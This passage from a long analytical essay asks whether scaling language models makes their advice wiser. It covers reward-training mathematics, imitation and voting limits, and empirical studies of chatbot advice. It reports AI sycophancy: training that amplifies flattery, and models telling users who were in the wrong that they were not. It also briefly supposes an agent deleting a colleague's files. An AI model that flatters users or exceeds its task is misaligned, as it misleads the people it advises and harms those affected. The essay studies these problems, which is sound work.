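$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, rewrites the quantity to be maximised as β ln Z − β D(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

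Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one answer's reward is 3β higher than another's, training multiplies the odds between them by e³, or about 20. The anthology cue also multiplied the odds of a wise answer by 20, so this difference in reward has about the same effect as the cue. Korbak and colleagues describe the reward as evidence that updates the pretrained model's beliefs, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also treats this kind of training as a way of conditioning a predictor. When β is small, training treats the evidence as nearly certain.

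The table applies the formula to the invented dilemma. One judge gives wise answers a reward of 1 and all other answers 0. The other gives wise answers 1 and flattering answers 2.

| β | Wise answers if the judge rewards only wisdom | Wise answers if the judge rewards flattery more | Flattering answers with that second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 8% | 5.3% | 53% |
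| 1 | 13% | 4.5% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 2.1% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

Gentle training with the judge who likes flattery makes the model very slightly wiser, because wise answers still score above average. With stronger training, the model stops giving them. A developer who measured wisdom only after the gentle training would see an improvement and might conclude that more training would help.

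In this formula, a larger model can make a better π₀ and get closer to the ideal policy π*, but r comes from the judge. For Lean proofs, r is reliable, and even extremely rare answers can become common. This helps explain how a model that began by predicting human text could later find a proof that no human had written. For advice, r usually comes from people, who often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

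Larger models may have some protection from a bad judge. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a model agrees with a mistake is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it agreed before training. If a model usually answers correctly and almost never agrees with the mistake, training has little to amplify. This is a good reason to expect scale to help with matters of fact, but a weaker reason to expect it to help with personal advice, because human advisers often flatter people and a perfect predictor of those advisers would flatter them as often.

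Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to penalize agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop training from increasing it. They point out that such agreement is hard to detect reliably, since people often only imply what they believe. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, which is easy when a user names the wrong capital of Australia but not when a mother decides her son-in-law is lazy.

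Even with a perfect judge, training should not maximise reward alone. Korbak and colleagues note that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. A model that has collapsed in this way no longer shows how uncertain it was, and an adviser ought to know when a decision is a close call.

### Predicting a wise speaker

The invented example treats wisdom as a fixed share of the text, which makes scaling look less promising than it is. A defender of scaling can argue that the text includes the words of wise people, and that predicting those words perfectly would require modelling their judgement.

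A small model predicting the transcript of an experienced mediator talking to a family she has never met can lower its loss by learning her favourite phrases. To predict her next question as well as possible, a model also has to track what she has noticed, what she thinks the brothers really want and why she just changed the subject. In the limit, its answers have the same distribution as hers in every situation that occurs in such transcripts, so if her answers are wise, the model's are too. Because the context identifies the speaker, the model matches her answers rather than the average over all sources.

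There is a little evidence that prediction leads to models of this kind. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in written records of chess games, without giving it the rules or showing it the board, but its internal representations still reflected which side was winning and who the players were. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses a similar experiment, in which a network trained on legal moves in the board game Othello formed a representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues add that another study found something more like a large collection of rules of thumb, and that the evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves was weak. A board position is also much simpler than a mediator's judgement.

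The argument is still strong because it is about the limit, where the model has no error left to remove. It shows that a perfect predictor could give wise answers, but not that it would give them by default, since it would predict a con man equally well. In Aristotle's terms, discussed in the previous section, this ability is closer to skill than to practical wisdom.

Imitation also causes problems when the person being imitated can see things the model can't. Suppose the mediator can see the family's kitchen, and in 3% of such transcripts she brings up heavy drinking because she notices signs of it that nobody has mentioned. A perfect predictor will bring up drinking about 3% of the time. But if nothing in the text distinguishes the families who drink, it will be no more likely to bring it up with them than with the others. The mediator's remark was wise because of what she saw, whereas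 the model would be guessing, and scaling would only make it guess at the right rate. Giving the model a camera would help, and so would training it to ask questions.

### Can the model be wiser than all its sources?

Defenders can go further and argue that a model could combine many people's judgement into something better than any one person's. Suppose 101 advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 55% of the time. The probability that the majority is right is

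$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}(0.55)^k(0.45)^{101-k} \approx 0.84$$

With 1,001 advisers, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, even though each adviser is barely more accurate than a coin flip, because their errors mostly cancel out. A language model is trained on the writing of far more than 1,001 advisers.

Zhang and colleagues showed that sampling from a model at a low temperature amounts to this kind of vote. Lower temperatures favour the model's most likely options, and near zero it nearly always picks the top one. The researchers trained chess models on human games, leaving out players above a certain rating. At low temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each played at about 1500. Lower temperature helped a lot in a few positions and only a little in most, which fits the idea that amateurs play reasonably until they make a serious blunder,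 and that different amateurs blunder in different ways. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this was because those players' moves were less varied.

This is an exception to the rule that an imitator cannot outperform its best source, because the model no longer samples from the distribution it learned. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. Later AI systems have found such solutions in mathematics, but they used training and search methods that do much more than take a vote.

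Voting depends on the advisers' errors being independent. Suppose that every adviser has the same misconception on 30% of questions. To be right 55% of the time overall, each must be right about 79% of the time on the rest. The majority of 101 advisers is then wrong on the 30% and right on nearly all the other questions, or about 70% overall, and a million advisers would do no better. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each of the 101 advisers were independently right only 45% of the time, the majority would be right about 16% of the time.

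When there are more than two possible answers, the wise answer can be the most common one even if only a minority give it. In the invented dilemma, suppose the wise advisers all recommend the same thing and the foolish ones scatter among hundreds of recommendations. At a temperature near zero, the model would then give the wise answer every time, though only 5% of its sources did. But if the flattering 30% all give the same answer, such as "you did nothing wrong", the model will give that answer every time instead. Solomon's paradox suggests that people do tend to make similar errors about their own lives, and adding more people with the same bias would not cancel it out.

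In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model can surpass its sources when they share errors. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about them, and trained small language models on the writing. When each expert had 20% of the facts right but made independent errors, a model trained on 100 experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly.

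Shared misconceptions were less harmful if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This may be how models learn law, since lawyers write much more about law than other people do. It is less promising for wisdom, because almost everyone has opinions about marriage and children, and people with poor judgement write about them at least as much as others do. Someone who recognises how little they know about another person's marriage may even write less.

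The hardest test required the model to combine facts that no single expert had. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, and the model had to give the birthplace of the company's founder. It answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% when it was allowed to write out the intermediate step. In preliminary experiments, a larger model did little better, although the models were small by today's standards. Wise advice often requires combining knowledge in this way, such as what a doctor knows about an illness and what a daughter knows about her father. These results suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps with this more than size does, at least in small models.

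### What Yuan proves about an ideal model

*On the Power of Foundation Models* (Yuan, 2022) asks what a foundation model could do with infinite data, infinite computation and no error on its pretraining task. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by their relations to one another. For a language model, the objects are texts, and an arrow leads from one text to another that continues it. A task is a rule that gives each object an answer in a way that respects the arrows. An ideal model has learned all these relations perfectly. Yuan later explains that infinite resources are only a vivid way to describe such a model, and that the theorems also apply to an ideal model of a small dataset.

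The first theorem is about prompting, in which the user gives the model instructions without changing it. Prompting can solve a task if and only if the task is representable, which means that some object already has exactly the relations to everything else that the task requires. For a language model, there must be a prompt that makes its predictions correct for every input. This condition is close to a definition of a prompt that works, but it shows that perfect prediction does not guarantee that such a prompt exists. In one of Yuan's examples, a model learns only to tell how far an image is rotated. Even if it does this perfectly, there may be no prompt that makes it recognise what is in the image.

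In the invented dilemma, the anthology cue falls short of Yuan's standard because only 51% of the answers that follow it are wise. A perfect prompt for wisdom may exist, but it would have to work for every dilemma, including ones the anthology's editors would have misjudged.

The second theorem is about fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Given enough resources, including training data for the task, an ideal model with fine-tuning can solve any task defined on its category. To apply this to wisdom, a developer would fine-tune the model on wise answers. But the proof assumes that fine-tuning learns the task perfectly, and somebody has to supply the examples. A developer with an unlimited stock of dilemmas and reliably wise answers would already have solved most of the problem, so the theorem does not prove that scaling can reach wisdom. Yuan describes the result as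 a raw upper bound that shows what may be possible in future.

Pretraining also restricts what fine-tuning can do. If the model represents two inputs identically, no later training that relies on that representation can separate them. Suppose advice columnists routinely overlook signs of fear in letters from unhappy wives, and give frightened women the same advice as bored ones. A model trained only to predict these replies might not represent the difference either. Training on many kinds of text makes this less likely, because predicting other texts will depend on the difference.

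A further theorem explains how a model can represent things it has never seen, such as a chair shaped like an avocado. If a mapping from texts to images preserves all the relations between the texts, what the model has learned about texts carries over to images. The theorem does not by itself show that what a model learns from writing about life carries over to life. It would apply only if the mapping from texts to life also preserved these relations, which critics such as Peschl and colleagues doubt.

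### Doing more with more

Krakauer and colleagues question whether even very broad ability of this kind would amount to intelligence. They distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is emergent when a new and simpler internal organisation produces success at a task. Intelligence is the use of a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy, as when physicists use the inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. A calculator, by contrast, contains many efficient procedures but cannot adapt one to a new purpose. They sum up intelligence as "less is more", and think that a language model may instead be using more resources to do more.

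Krakauer and colleagues argue that a system trained on enough information about the world could end up with an internal counterpart for every external detail, and so would not need a simpler model of how things work. On this view, unlimited scaling could remove the pressure that makes people look for general ideas. A system that perfectly predicted the mediator might only store what she would say in each of an enormous number of cases, without having judgement like hers.

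That is possible in principle, but no real model could work entirely like this. There are far too many possible conversations for any system to store a reply to each, so a finite model that predicts new ones well has to find regularities they share. Developers also usually enlarge the training data along with the model, which maintains the pressure to generalise. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues called emergent intelligence in language models unproven. The Riemann proof is stronger evidence of general ability than any they had, though its enormous length makes it a poor example of doing more with less.

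Much of what people call wisdom does look like "less is more". The aunt who asks her nephew what he would tell his daughter to do is using one simple idea that works for farms, marriages and careers. If the advice is good, the nephew has no reason to care whether it comes from such an idea or from a vast store of special cases. The difference would matter when he brought a problem unlike any in the store. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theory yet of which tasks a model can master just by getting larger and which require a change in its internal organisation.

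## Experiments that score or rate AI advice

The mathematics of prediction does not establish how good real models' advice is. Researchers have tested it mainly by scoring models' answers against a standard, or by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that developers have since replaced. The scores are therefore out of date, but the problems with the methods would affect a test of any model.

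### A wisdom score for GPT-4

In *Dear AI*, a 2024 BBC article, the science writer David Robson describes asking Igor Grossmann whether a chatbot could reason wisely. Grossmann wrote prompts based on letters to the advice column Dear Abby and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and Anthropic's Claude Opus (2024). Three research assistants scored the answers on the aspects of wise reasoning that Grossmann looks for in people.

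In one letter, a newly married woman complained that her husband insisted that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 replied that the outcome depended on how well the couple communicated. It suggested agreeing on a bedtime, accepting separate ones or seeing a counsellor. The answer scored 2 out of 3 each for recognising that things could change, seeking a compromise and predicting how the conflict might be resolved. It scored 0 for both intellectual humility and considering different perspectives. This pattern was fairly typical of both models. Robson says the models did roughly as well as people. Grossmann thought they could be seen as doing better than people on several dimensions, but not on humility.

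GPT-4's zero for humility seems deserved. It called the husband's behaviour controlling and unhealthy based only on his wife's account, and it did not ask why bedtime mattered so much to him.

This analysis is the most direct test of the question, but it is weak evidence. Grossmann called it "quick and dirty", and a firm comparison would need many more trials in which people and chatbots answered exactly the same prompts. Dear Abby's letters and replies may also have been in the training data.

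A newer model could probably score higher on humility without being any humbler. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of how models argue about moral dilemmas, found that they often began with qualifications, such as that reasonable people disagree or that context might change the judgement. A rater might well give marks for these qualifications, but they could introduce an answer to any letter asking for advice. If the letter complained about a husband, for example, they wouldn't show that the answer took into account that his side was missing.

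*CLASH* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models notice when a case is unclear. Models judged high-stakes dilemmas from several people's perspectives, including cases where the person would be ambivalent. They struggled to recognise ambivalence, and none excelled at both the clear-cut and the ambivalent cases. Within a model family, versions that reasoned at length before answering generally did better on the clear-cut cases and worse on the ambivalent ones. The extra reasoning seems to have made them more decisive.

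More recently, *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gave nine families of models a questionnaire of dilemmas and scored them from 0 to 100 on five virtues. Practical wisdom had the highest average, 90.4, and temperance the lowest, 76.9. Aristotle thought nobody could be practically wise without being good, so this gap fits poorly with his view. The result shows that the models usually choose what the questionnaire's designers consider wise. The practical wisdom scores are too close to show much about which model is wiser, with GPT at 92.3, Gemini at 90.6 and Claude at 89.3.

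### Choosing the best response

In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave chatbots an established test of teamwork. For each of 12 difficult situations, the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible actions. The marking key came from 109 experts who had rated the actions, and it was not public, so the chatbots could not have learned it from the internet. Scores run from −24 to 24, and guessing would give about 0.

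Mittelstädt and colleagues gave the test to five chatbots, ten times each, and compared them with 276 people applying to become pilots. Such applicants tend to do well on tests like this, and these had a strong reason to try.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| you.com's assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
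| Google Gemini | 13.9 |

These were all 2024 versions. The applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 3.27, so Claude scored about 1.6 standard deviations above their average. If their scores follow a bell curve, Claude did better than roughly 94% of them.

In one of the situations, no chatbot picked the experts' best action in any of its ten runs, although 59% of the applicants did. All five correctly picked the worst action every time. The chatbots' ratings of how effective each action would be also mostly agreed more closely with one another than with the experts' ratings. An employee who asked a second chatbot to check the first one's advice might therefore get the same mistake twice. Asking the same chatbot again could produce a contradictory answer, because Gemini and you.com's assistant sometimes picked the same action as the best in one run and the worst in another.

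Models also do well on tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, published in 2025, reports that six models averaged 81% on five such tests, compared with 56% for people.

Multiple-choice tests leave out much of an adviser's work, because someone else has already decided which facts matter and thought of the options. Willa, whose children were arguing about money, had to notice for herself whether one was taking advantage of the other. She could have skipped this step, the hardest one, if a test question had mentioned it. Still, the teamwork test is good evidence that the chatbots of 2024 could usually pick out a sensible response to a difficult colleague from a list.

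### Which advice people prefer

Open-ended advice has no answer key, so many researchers ask people to compare answers without telling them who wrote each one. Howe, Fay and colleagues, in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), took 50 letters from ten well-known newspaper columns and had GPT-4 answer them in June 2023. About 400 people each read one letter with the columnist's reply and GPT-4's. They clearly tended to find GPT-4's reply more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

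GPT-4's replies were about twice as long as the human ones, so Howe and colleagues repeated the survey with about 400 more people and replies of roughly equal length. People still preferred GPT-4's replies. They could not reliably tell which reply came from a computer, yet 77% in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer their own question. Howe and colleagues point out that nobody had told them whether the reply they preferred came from GPT-4 or a human, and that knowing might have changed their minds.

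Some of GPT-4's appeal may have come from its manner. The Conversation's *Move over, agony aunt* reports that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave poor social advice, but not because it misunderstood what the user needed to do. If so, GPT-4 may have improved more in tact than in judgement. Tact is part of giving good advice, since people often ignore an adviser who seems not to have listened, but it can also make bad advice persuasive.

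In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages about why an action was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best written by 68 philosophy undergraduates. Participants judged which writer showed more of traits such as intelligence, trustworthiness and compassion. Nearly all assumed both writers were human.

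Aharoni and colleagues scored each quality by subtracting the number of times a participant chose the computer from the number of times they chose the student. The median was −3 for intelligence, −1 for virtue and 0 for compassion, and −1.4 for all ten qualities combined. If nobody had answered "no preference", a score of −1.4 would mean choosing the computer 5.7 times out of ten. The preference was therefore widespread but mild. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of the participants identified the computer's passage correctly more than half the time.

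This experiment hardly tests wisdom. The actions included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and most people already know what is wrong with armed robbery. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the model's apparent superiority to style. The model's passages were also slightly longer than the students', so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the preference was due to better reasoning.

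The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist, is a harder adviser to match. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), Christian Terwiesch and colleagues at the Wharton School compared his replies to 20 dilemmas with those of a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The column published the dilemmas after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have read Appiah's replies. The researchers told GPT-4 to copy his style, which made it harder for raters to favour one side for style alone.

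Online participants, business students and a group of experts rated the two sources of advice about equally useful overall. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the experts, who included ethics professors and clergy, found neither source more useful, while randomly chosen participants preferred the AI's advice 59.6% of the time. In another study, people who were reluctant to take advice from a chatbot became more accepting after seeing how well it reasoned.

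Dillion and colleagues reported a stronger result for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. According to Scientific American, 900 people recruited online rated its advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Gary Marcus objected that ethical dilemmas seldom have clear right answers, and that a crowd's ratings may be a poor guide to the quality of ethical advice. His objection somewhat weakens Dillion and colleagues' result, but it weakens the Wharton study's less, because the experts in that study didn't find Appiah's advice more useful either.

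A newspaper column is an imperfect standard, though, because columnists write for thousands of readers as well as the person with the problem, and they can't ask questions before replying. Matching Appiah under those conditions is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model would match him in an hour's conversation with someone whose marriage was failing.

### Advice that depends on the wording

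Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models sometimes give the opposite advice when a question is asked differently, which a person who reads only one answer can't detect. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans.

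When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When breaking a moral rule would do more good overall, they usually favoured doing nothing, and this tendency, called omission bias, was stronger than in people. A second study with 490 people found the same bias. It also found that, unlike people, the models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" recommended the opposite choice.

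Suppose a woman has promised to keep a secret but thinks her friend needs to know it. She could ask "Should I tell her?" or "Should I keep quiet?" A model with only an omission bias would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, consistently advising her to keep quiet. A model that also leaned towards "no" might answer no to both. In an invented example, such a model recommends telling the friend in 20% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second. The average, 40%, shows how far it favours telling her, while the 40-point gap between the two figures comes entirely from the wording.

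The bias towards "no" is a flaw, because no account of wisdom makes the right choice depend on which way round a question is phrased. None of the preference studies could have detected it, since their raters saw only one wording of each dilemma. Whether the omission bias is also a flaw is debatable, because caution can be wise. Maier told PsyPost, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that people should not rely uncritically on models that are good at giving answers that only appear compelling.

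Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They concluded that earlier claims about those judgements could not stand because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the results.

Grizzard and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's moral ratings of 60 situations with people's. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated, but Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* reports clear gaps in 52 of the situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

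Ratings can correlate highly despite such gaps because correlation does not measure how far apart the ratings are. If people rated three actions −2, 0 and 2 and a model rated them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation would be a perfect 1, though the model would be far too harsh about the first action and too generous about the last. An adviser that exaggerated in this way might call a thoughtless remark unforgivable.

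One version of ChatGPT used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and another used 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. If the human ratings were averages over many people, that could explain some of the difference, because averages can take many values even when each person uses only a few scores. The study also measures how closely ChatGPT resembles people, but a wise adviser would sometimes disagree with most people.

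### Advice that is liked and advice that does good

The most important evidence about ratings comes from experiments that also examined how the advice affected its recipients. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which Science published in 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models from leading developers endorsed what users had done. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, irresponsibility and other potentially harmful conduct.

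Reddit votes don't settle moral questions, and another language model classified the answers. But the first result would be harmless only if the models were right and the forum wrong about half the time, which is hard to believe.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments that randomly assigned participants to get either flattering or more critical advice. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read an AI's reply. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows how participants who got flattering advice differed from those who got critical advice.

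| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the advice's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The flattering AI made people less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour, yet they rated its advice as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The flattering AI also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect. GPT-4 similarly scored zero for perspectives in Grossmann's test.

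The evidence has limits. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, not whether anyone apologised. They compared flattering advice with critical advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may exist because the critical AI made people more conciliatory than they would have been alone. Being less willing to apologise is also harmful only if an apology is due. That is fairly safe to assume in the first experiment, where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, but less safe in the second, where nobody had heard the other side.

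Even so, the experiments undermine any direct inference from high ratings to good advice, because the same advice got better ratings and probably had worse effects. The inference is especially unsafe when people rate advice about their own problems. The people who rated Howe's columnists and Appiah were reading about strangers' lives, and Solomon's paradox suggests that people judge other people's problems better than their own. They also had less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at somebody else. However, the participants in the first of Cheng's experiments only imagined that the conflict was theirs, and they still preferred to hear that they were right.

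The distinction matters because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. But in another experiment it cites, by Landes and colleagues, few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This caution offers little protection against bad advice from fluent models, because they seldom argue badly.

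Researchers can make ratings more informative by changing who the raters are and what they judge. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) recruited people who give advice for a living, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, to compare well-being advice from models and from Reddit without knowing the source. These professionals may have seen similar advice fail, but they still have to predict whether an answer would help, and the paper notes a lack of rigorous evidence about how effective such advice is.

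*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) gives its raters the user's goal and, where relevant, the constraint that makes the easy answer wrong. They are instructed to ignore tone, politeness and whether they would follow the advice themselves. For example, a man might want to keep his job but ask how to tell his boss exactly what he thinks of her. People might like a warm reply about the value of honesty, but it could get him sacked, so these raters should mark it down. The method works only where someone can state the goal in advance, though, and people often ask for advice because they don't know what they want.

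To find out whether advice does good, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different advisers and check months later how they and the others involved were doing. The study would have to include the others because a husband may be delighted with advice that makes his wife miserable. It would be slow and need many participants, but it would measure the effects of the advice, which no one can see by reading a single answer.

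### Why a good answer does not establish a trait

A high rating for an AI's answer does not imply that the AI will probably judge well next month, on a different problem, or when someone is pressing it to judge badly, all of which we imply when we call a person wise.

Repeating a test helps less than it might seem. Suppose a model's score on a dilemma varies with the wording, with a variance of σ²_w, and also varies by chance from one run to the next, with a variance of σ²_r. If a researcher uses m wordings and runs each of them n times, the variance of the average score is

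$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mn}$$

If a model's scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points from wording and 5 from chance, the average of ten runs of a single wording is uncertain by about 10.1 points, almost as much as one run. Running each of ten wordings once reduces the uncertainty to about 3.5 points. Mittelstädt and colleagues ran each chatbot ten times, which showed that Claude was consistent on that test, but not that it would choose the same actions if the situations were worded differently. The same reasoning applies to dilemmas, because a model that does well on ten letters about marriage may do badly on one about a dying parent.

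People's wisdom varies between situations too, so it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model. But psychologists have some evidence that people's scores on tests like the one Mittelstädt and colleagues used predict helpful and empathetic behaviour. Mittelstädt's team says it is unclear whether the same holds for chatbots, and that their results do not show that a model would itself behave in a socially competent way. A model could recognise the considerate action every time it took the test and still delete a colleague's files when acting as an agent.

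It is also unclear whether wisdom would belong to the model or to the chatbot built on it. Companies add hidden instructions to their chatbots, and Mittelstädt and colleagues note that these can influence a chatbot's social judgements and apparent personality. Two chatbots built on the same model might therefore get different wisdom scores. Employers' instructions change people's manner too, but we would hesitate to call someone wise if one paragraph from a manager could reverse their judgement.

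*Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) proposes judging a system by how its decisions change over time. A wise system should revise a recommendation when it receives relevant new information, such as an audit that reveals a new risk, but keep a justified restriction when someone merely repeats a request more forcefully. The framework defines artificial wisdom by this behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness.

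The letter about bedtimes shows how this could work. After GPT-4 has advised the wife, she might add that her husband works early shifts and wakes whenever she comes to bed, which is a reason to reconsider whether he is controlling. Or she might insist, without giving any reason to reconsider, that he is selfish and that any sensible person would agree. If half the follow-up messages contain new evidence and half contain only pressure, a model that never changes its advice will respond correctly half the time, and so will a model that always gives way. Both could give the same first answer to her letter as a model that responds correctly to both kinds of message.

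## Larger and newer models: which components of wisdom improve

To test whether scaling makes models wiser, researchers have to compare models, ideally ones that differ only in scale. Most comparisons are between an older and a newer model, which usually differ in design, training data and post-training as well as size.

### Newer does not mean larger

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied with the equivalent figures for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He now thinks algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training, has been the main source of recent gains in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*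 (2026), a Chinese report on his article, adds that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, two years of better methods would match the gain from a 36-fold increase in computation, but that improvement doesn't count as scaling.

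The published figures show how much capability can change while pretraining loss stays the same. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses cannot be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
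| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model and predicted text better than the other three from OpenAI, and it scored 10 points above GPT-4o. But o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss began to fall quickly again only in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits this account, since the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, about when reasoning models and reinforcement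 learning became important.

So if GPT-5.2 gives wiser advice than GPT-4, that is evidence about post-training but very little evidence about bigger or better pretraining. The loss figures Pachocki reports also measure only how well the models predict OpenAI's own code, which may be a good guide to their general ability but seems a poor way to measure progress in advising people on family quarrels.

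A fairer test compares small and large models that one developer trained at the same time in the same way. This test is still imperfect because developers often train their small models partly on the output of their large ones, and a small model may do well because of that training.

### Separating wisdom from general ability

Suppose a new model beats its predecessor on a test of ethics. It also knows more and reads questions more carefully, which could be the whole reason. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a check for this. They take many models' scores on ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and rescale them so that every test has the same average and spread. Then they combine the scores into one number for each model:

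$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Here z is model i's rescaled score on test j. The weights w, whose squares add up to 1, make c vary as much as possible across models, so c is the first principal component. Models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on the others, so c works as a measure of general capability. The last step is to correlate c with the models' scores on a safety test.

In an invented example, five models have capability scores (c) of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. They score 55, 62, 70, 79 and 84 on an ethics quiz, and 60, 48, 66, 52 and 59 on a test of how well they avoid flattery. Capability has a correlation of almost 1 with the quiz scores and about 0.04 with the flattery scores. Someone could have used the models' mathematics scores to predict how they did on the quiz, but not on the flattery test.

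Ren and colleagues found that many common safety tests correlate strongly with capability. They warned that a company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. The finding is more welcome for the question of wisdom, because the intelligence-completeness thesis, that a sufficiently intelligent system is wise, predicts this sort of correlation. A critic of scaling should instead expect some components of wisdom to behave like the flattery test.

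A high correlation between capability and score does not prove that scale caused the improvement, because the more capable models in such a sample usually had more post-training too. Even a perfect correlation is compatible with low scores. Five models' scores could rise from 15 to 19 out of 100 in step with their capability, and the best model would still score too low to be called ethical.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's estimate, uses a different method to derive a single capability score, which works even if two models haven't been run on the same test. This helps with comparisons over several years, because models now master most tests within a few years or even months, and a test that every new model passes can't be used to rank them.

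### Knowing what one does not know

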